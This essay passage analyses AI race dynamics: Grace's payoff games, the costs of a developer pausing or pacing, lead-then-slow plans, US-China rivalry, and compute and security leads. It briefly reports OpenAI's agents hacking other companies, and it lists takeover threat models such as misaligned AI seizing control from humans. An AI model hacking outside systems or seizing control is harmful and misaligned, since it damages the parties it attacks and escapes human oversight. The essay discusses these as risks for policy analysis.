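The argument usually compares a full pause with full speed. Katja Grace objected to this kind of thinking in the 2022 essay discussed earlier. She suspected that people who worry about AI treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They reason that if nobody can stall AI forever, stalling it gains no time, and that if restraint has some commercial cost, the cost is overwhelming. She pointed out that economic forces are often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

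Grace also listed ways to slow AI that fall far short of stopping. People can move researchers and money from dangerous work to other work, agree in advance on precautions for defined situations, and limit the supply of chips. Laboratories can also slow other laboratories, for example by publishing less of the research that helps them. The defences against distillation are a recent example, since they let a careful developer slow its less careful rivals without going faster itself.

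How much a company gives up depends on how much it slows down. If it starts level with its rivals and works at 90 percent of its usual speed for a year, it ends up 1.2 months behind. At 75 percent it is three months behind, and at half speed six months, roughly as far behind as the best open-weight models. A company 1.2 months behind still has customers, staff and influence in Congress, but at six months behind it may have fewer customers and staff and less influence.

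Nobody has measured how quickly influence declines between those points. It could fall steeply at first if customers always switch to the best model, and Amodei's description of a six-week delay as "very substantial" suggests he fears this. But a developer that falls behind can catch up, as Anthropic did when it went from trailing OpenAI in 2023 to being at or near the front three years later.

Catching up may become harder, however. Ho raises, as a wildcard, the possibility that frontier companies will pull away even if their advantage in chips stays the same, because they can run more of the best AI models to speed up their own research. If that happens, a company that falls three months behind may never catch up. So the risk of losing influence is a weak reason to reject modest restraint early on, but a stronger one once AI does much of the research.

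### The grey zone between safe and dangerous

A careful developer might accept losing its place at the frontier if pausing would alert the world to the danger. Williams and Freund thought it could, because a company that stops at great expense shows that it believes its own warnings. That might push governments and rivals to solve the problem together.

Karnofsky doubts this because of the grey zone he describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He and METR had originally imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now thinks there are two lines, possibly far apart, as they proved to be for the risk that Claude would help novices make weapons.

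If Anthropic had stopped work in May 2025, when it crossed the first of those lines, a nine-month pause would have used up any lead it had, and it would still have had nothing convincing to show for it. Karnofsky expects that a company raising such an unconvincing alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would raise money and recruit staff more easily. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", so he rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would like to cooperate if they could trust each other. He believes some of these companies would not want to cooperate even then.

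The disagreement is partly about whom a pause can persuade. Outsiders can infer from a pause what a company believes, but not why. A pause can persuade people who trust the company's judgement, but in the grey zone the company has little to offer anyone else. Outside evaluators who have seen the private evidence could help persuade the rest, because they can say that a worry is reasonable before anyone can prove it right. A company also loses less credibility over an unnecessary pause if the pause was short and had a stated purpose and end, though outsiders would still tire of such pauses if they came too often.

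The events of 2026 test these views only a little. OpenAI paused in July after its agents had hacked other companies, when it was already obvious that something had gone wrong. Axios reported that Altman called the hacking the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he then said in an interview that the industry might have to pace AI development. Anthropic's November delay is closer to the case in dispute because it followed no incident. It did not make the company a laughing stock, and OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. But the delay was too short and too recent to show whether a long pause would lead rivals to slow down too or help them overtake.

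Karnofsky also argued that being in front makes a company the most credible one to propose a draw, because nobody can say that it only wants to avoid losing. A company further back that asked for a speed limit would have to overcome that suspicion.

### When racing is the right answer to a race

Grace also questioned whether developers are in the kind of race that the argument assumes. She compared three games with the same basic payoffs, in which a player loses one unit by building and takes ten from the other by building alone. The plain arms race has no risk of disaster, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In what she called the suicide race, any building destroys everything, and each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Her third game, described earlier, has a 50 percent chance of disaster, and each player does best by copying the other.

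Working through her numbers for every chance of disaster gives the boundaries between the three:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 45%** | Build | Build |
| **45% to 90%** | Hold back | Build |
| **Above 90%** | Hold back | Hold back |

In these games, a disaster lowers a player's payoff by ten units, the same as losing to the rival. Someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as losing should set it at 100, and the lower boundary, below which a player should build, then falls from 45 percent to about 8. Amodei, who estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, should build if a disaster is set at ten units and copy his rival if it is set at 100. For players who should copy, it matters a great deal whether a rival would hold back if asked, so talking to rivals is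 more useful than outrunning them.

The upper boundary stays at 90 percent however bad the disaster is. In Grace's games, a rival that builds creates all of the danger, and a second builder adds none. This is the replacement premise in its strongest form, and it explains why the premise makes building look so reasonable. The answer can change if a second builder adds danger by shortening the race or pushing the first to cut corners. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 100 units and has a 20 percent chance of happening when the rival builds alone. A careful developer then does better to hold back if joining in would raise that chance by more than seven percentage points. In Gan's model, described earlier, a third identical company raised the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent.

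A careful developer may instead lower the danger, because its research helps its rivals or its example leads them to behave better. In that case it should build even if it expects no prize. The dispute therefore depends on whether one more careful competitor makes the whole race safer or more dangerous, and by how much. Grace's point that a careful winner helps little if nobody yet knows how to make AI safe enough also applies to a careful competitor.

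### Staying near the frontier and pushing it

Anthropic compares a developer that pauses with others that carry on. If the premises of its argument hold, a careful developer has good reason to keep its models close to the best available, so that it can do relevant research, earn enough to fund it, and have rivals and officials listen. None of these benefits obviously requires the developer to build a model more capable than everyone else's.

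The argument that others would soon build the same system anyway cannot justify extending the frontier. If they would, a developer gains almost no lead by building it first. If they would not, building it brings the danger forward and gives weaker companies new methods to copy and new output to train on. Rivals' carelessness does not justify it either, because a company can keep up with careless rivals without running ahead of them.

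Defenders can answer that influence grows with rank. Amodei thinks his company's example works better from the front, and Karnofsky's point about proposing a draw applies only to a leader. These are reasons to lead, but they need more support than the argument against pausing. Anthropic was behind when it set the example for the 11 frameworks that followed its own. Senior people at several companies, including some that were not in front, called for pacing in July 2026, and Altman had already talked to his staff about a joint pause before Amodei published his proposal.

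Staying level is also hard in practice. Companies plan training runs months ahead and do not know what their rivals have kept back, so a company aiming to stay level may end up two months behind or one month ahead. If its model turns out to be the best, the company can use it for safety research first, delay its release, or hold it back from capability research. Anthropic's 14-day wait does the last of these. The wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so it makes the same distinction between keeping up and pushing ahead.

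The argument against pausing alone, that less careful developers would take the leader's place, is also a problem for lead-then-slow. That plan works only if they can't do so when the leader slows down in the last stretch. Unless the leader is well ahead of every careless rival by then, the argument will be more persuasive than it is today, because AI will be speeding up research and a company that falls behind may not recover.

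One possible answer is that a group of companies can share a lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to one another, but all three are perhaps four to ten months ahead of the developers with the weakest safeguards. If they slowed down together, they could use some of that time without handing the frontier to anyone less careful. Most of the developers they would have to worry about are in China, so the rest of the argument is about rivalry between states.

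## When governments use the argument

A government can treat its companies' lead over foreign rivals as a national lead and make the same plan to get ahead now and be careful later. Unlike a company, it can keep advanced chips from its rival and order all its own developers to slow down together. But its rival is another government, which may respond to a growing lead with espionage, sabotage or war.

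### The national version of the plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to compete fiercely with China, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If necessary, the country could "cash in" parts of its lead to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He thought researchers might solve alignment within months, so he cared a great deal whether the American lead was one to two years or one to two months. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he expected Washington to negotiate from this position of strength and oversee an international safety regime.

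Amodei's essay of April 2025 also proposed using up part of a lead. In his 2026 essays, he instead wants to keep the lead so that democratic countries can go slower without an authoritarian state overtaking them. In September, he wanted companies in democratic countries to slow down together without giving up the American lead. In November, he asked the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

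Racing for national advantage does not involve a promise to slow down later. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Neither aim includes a point at which the country should let its lead shrink, whereas under lead-then-slow a shrinking lead can mean that the plan is working.

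### The case against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 against racing for national advantage. They say a country races if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei now supports half of this policy. He wants export controls to slow Chinese companies, but he also wants American law to slow American ones.

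People who favour racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that another country is racing for it or will, and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that winning may not bring dominance, and that countries have better options.

Their claim about catastrophe applies to lead-then-slow as well. They describe five dangers:

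- Misaligned AI could take control from humans.
- A small group could use well-aligned AI to seize power.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions could add up to a general breakdown.
- People could gradually hand control to AI because competitors do.

Alignment research addresses only the first of these. The others depend partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build, so a few months of extra alignment work at the end would do little about them. A promise to slow down may not reduce the danger of war either, because China can see an American lead without knowing whether the United States sincerely intends to use it to slow down.

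Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is becoming too dangerous. Such tests have little value if the developer cannot stop when they show danger, and competitive pressure makes stopping harder. A supporter of lead-then-slow can answer that a lead makes stopping possible. That is a fair answer if the government also has the legal power to stop its companies and is willing to use it. A government that has spent years opposing every rule because it might help a rival may have neither the power nor the will.

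The doubt about dominance applies mostly to the argument for national advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive against a rival one step behind. A country at capability level 30, for example, might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Lead-then-slow doesn't need dominance, only some months for safety work. But the lead has to last that long, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a well-resourced state could steal the leading model, which would end the lead. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five stops such a state.

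If a narrow loss would not bring domination, a Chinese lead is less frightening and the case for hurrying now is weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little.

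Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing. Under deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, by covert means, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The two authors are unsure about this approach. A state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was being trained there, and better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large data centres. Deterrence, if it worked, would also rule out lead-then-slow, because a country that tried to build a long lead would invite sabotage.

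They are much more confident about cooperation, which could include joint safety research, shared rules for testing, and agreements that outsiders can verify. They summarise their argument by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after their arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither country races** | 3 | 5 |
| **It races and the other does not** | 4 | 3 |
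| **Both race** | 2 | 1 |
| **The other races and it does not** | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but with the revised payoffs it does better by holding back if its rival holds back too. Taken literally, the revised payoffs make holding back the better choice whenever the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little.

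Even in the revised game, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that a country can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself, and that a government convinced that a race is inevitable may start one. Defenders of an American lead usually assume that China is certain to race, so their disagreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is mainly about China.

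### What an October 2026 paper adds

Rendall, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and colleagues warn that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could lead to war, and that all countries could lose control of AI. All three could happen even to a country that sincerely planned to slow down later.

Rendall and colleagues argue that because states can count missiles but not AI capabilities, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and increase the tension over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues do not treat war as likely in every race, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. The danger would be much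 greater if one side could see its rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. He fears that superintelligence would allow lasting totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States. He also assumes that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

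That last objection applies the critics' doubt about companies to a state, where the people who decide whether to slow down may not be the people who made the plan. Truman's promise to stop work on the hydrogen bomb once there was a satisfactory agreement also left the decision to later presidents. In the United States, a new president can reverse a predecessor's AI policy before the time comes to slow down.

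Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. If they are right, racing to stay ahead of China could turn it into the rival that the plan's supporters fear. But a shortage of chips might also explain China's behaviour, which would then be weak evidence of what China would do with more chips. Rendall and colleagues also took the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. That evidence has been weaker since November, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

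Rendall and colleagues recommend safety research that the United States could do alone and then share. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can do and share safety research without having a lead or trusting its rival to slow down.

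### The size of the American lead

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimated that the United States led China by a few months in AI research and development on 29 October 2026. That fits Epoch AI's longer record, in which Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. But Parrack thinks computing power is the more important advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years.

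A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. By these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, and the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with about 29 percent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

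A developer with more chips can therefore slow to its rival's pace instead of stopping. In this example, that pace is a little over half the developer's full speed. It could hold that pace without losing any of its lead for as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

Parrack gives two further reasons why the United States could slow down without losing much. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not set it back much. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China in its economy and armed forces. If so, losing the research lead would be much less dangerous than Aschenbrenner feared.

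The argument's weak point is security. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods, and does not think the companies are on course to stop a determined state from doing so. Copying may also explain why the American lead is only a few months even though American laboratories can do research much faster. Parrack wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve security, which is also one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model.

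Chip controls directly preserve the lead in computing power, and they lengthen the research lead by slowing the rival. A rule that halved the speed of Chinese developers would turn a seven-month lead into a fourteen-month one without any American company going faster. The November restrictions may have an effect of that size on some companies, such as Moonshot. Sales of chips such as the H200 have the opposite effect. A lead that depends on controls can also shrink quickly if smugglers evade them or a later government relaxes them, perhaps during the slowdown they were meant to make safe.

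### Why a country cannot spend its lead while its companies race

Suppose three American companies are seven, six and five months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and everyone advances at the same speed. If the leading company stops, the second catches up after a month and then moves ahead, so the country has used only one month of its seven-month lead. If the top two stop, the third moves ahead after two months. The United States can use the rest of its lead only if all three stop.

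Nobody can therefore use a national lead to slow down unless the government makes a rule for all the companies or lets them agree on one. Amodei proposes coordination among democratic countries as a way to solve this problem. Without such a rule, the national argument gives each company another reason to hurry. The company can tell the public that its progress keeps the country ahead, although it cannot turn that lead into a slowdown.

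The same problem affects the advantage in computing power. The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and no American company controls all the American chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If the Chinese counterpart in the example had a quarter of China's computing power, a pooled Chinese project would have four times as much, slightly more than the leading American laboratory. A government that wanted to use its country's whole advantage would have to merge its companies' work or limit it by law, and either step would require far more control over them than Washington now has.

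### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

The White House has mostly talked about national advantage. After the calls for a slowdown in September, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended him and argued that slowing down would help Beijing.

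Trump's government has nevertheless taken two steps towards oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 30 September that the president and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* added that Washington was considering making the accord legally binding. Amodei wrote that the accord encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. These measures do not limit the pace of AI development, but they could make a later limit easier to enforce.

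The other step was an agreement with China during President Xi Jinping's state visit that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which nearly match. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

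An incident channel would be useful if, say, a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether it was an act of war. But it wouldn't limit how fast either country builds AI or let either check what the other is building. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs. It contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. Xi's remark is compatible with pacing but doesn't commit China to anything. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay in second place, so Beijing has reason to be wary of a proposal that promises to protect the American lead.

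### Pacing first or pausing first

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both think frontier AI is advancing too fast, and both want an agreement with China. They disagree about what the United States should do before it has one. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He would slow American companies by law and keep chips from China while negotiating.

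Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and American negotiators would try very hard to reach an agreement to slow down. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China too.

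Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. If it needs many years, as Lifland believes, the national version of lead-then-slow fails even if the government is completely sincere, because the United States could not plausibly gain a long enough lead, and only an international agreement could provide the time. Amodei is more optimistic, and his November essay says little about international coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be nearly enough.

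They also differ over how a pause would affect the negotiations. Amodei's plan keeps the American advantage as a source of pressure, but China may see an offer to slow down together as an attempt to make that advantage permanent. A pause would answer that suspicion, since the United States would be giving something up, but it could also tempt China to wait. If every American developer stopped and China took seven months to catch up, talks held every two months would allow only three meetings before the lead was gone. Chinese developers that rely on American models might take longer to catch up, and the American advantage in chips would make it easier to regain the lead afterwards.

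Lifland's fallback resembles the slowdown that would be possible on Parrack's figures, in which American developers use their extra chips to stay ahead without running at full speed. Like lead-then-slow, it would use an existing lead for safety, but it does not call for racing to get one. The United States could still lose its lead by misjudging how fast China is moving, so officials would need better information about Chinese laboratories than American companies now have about one another.
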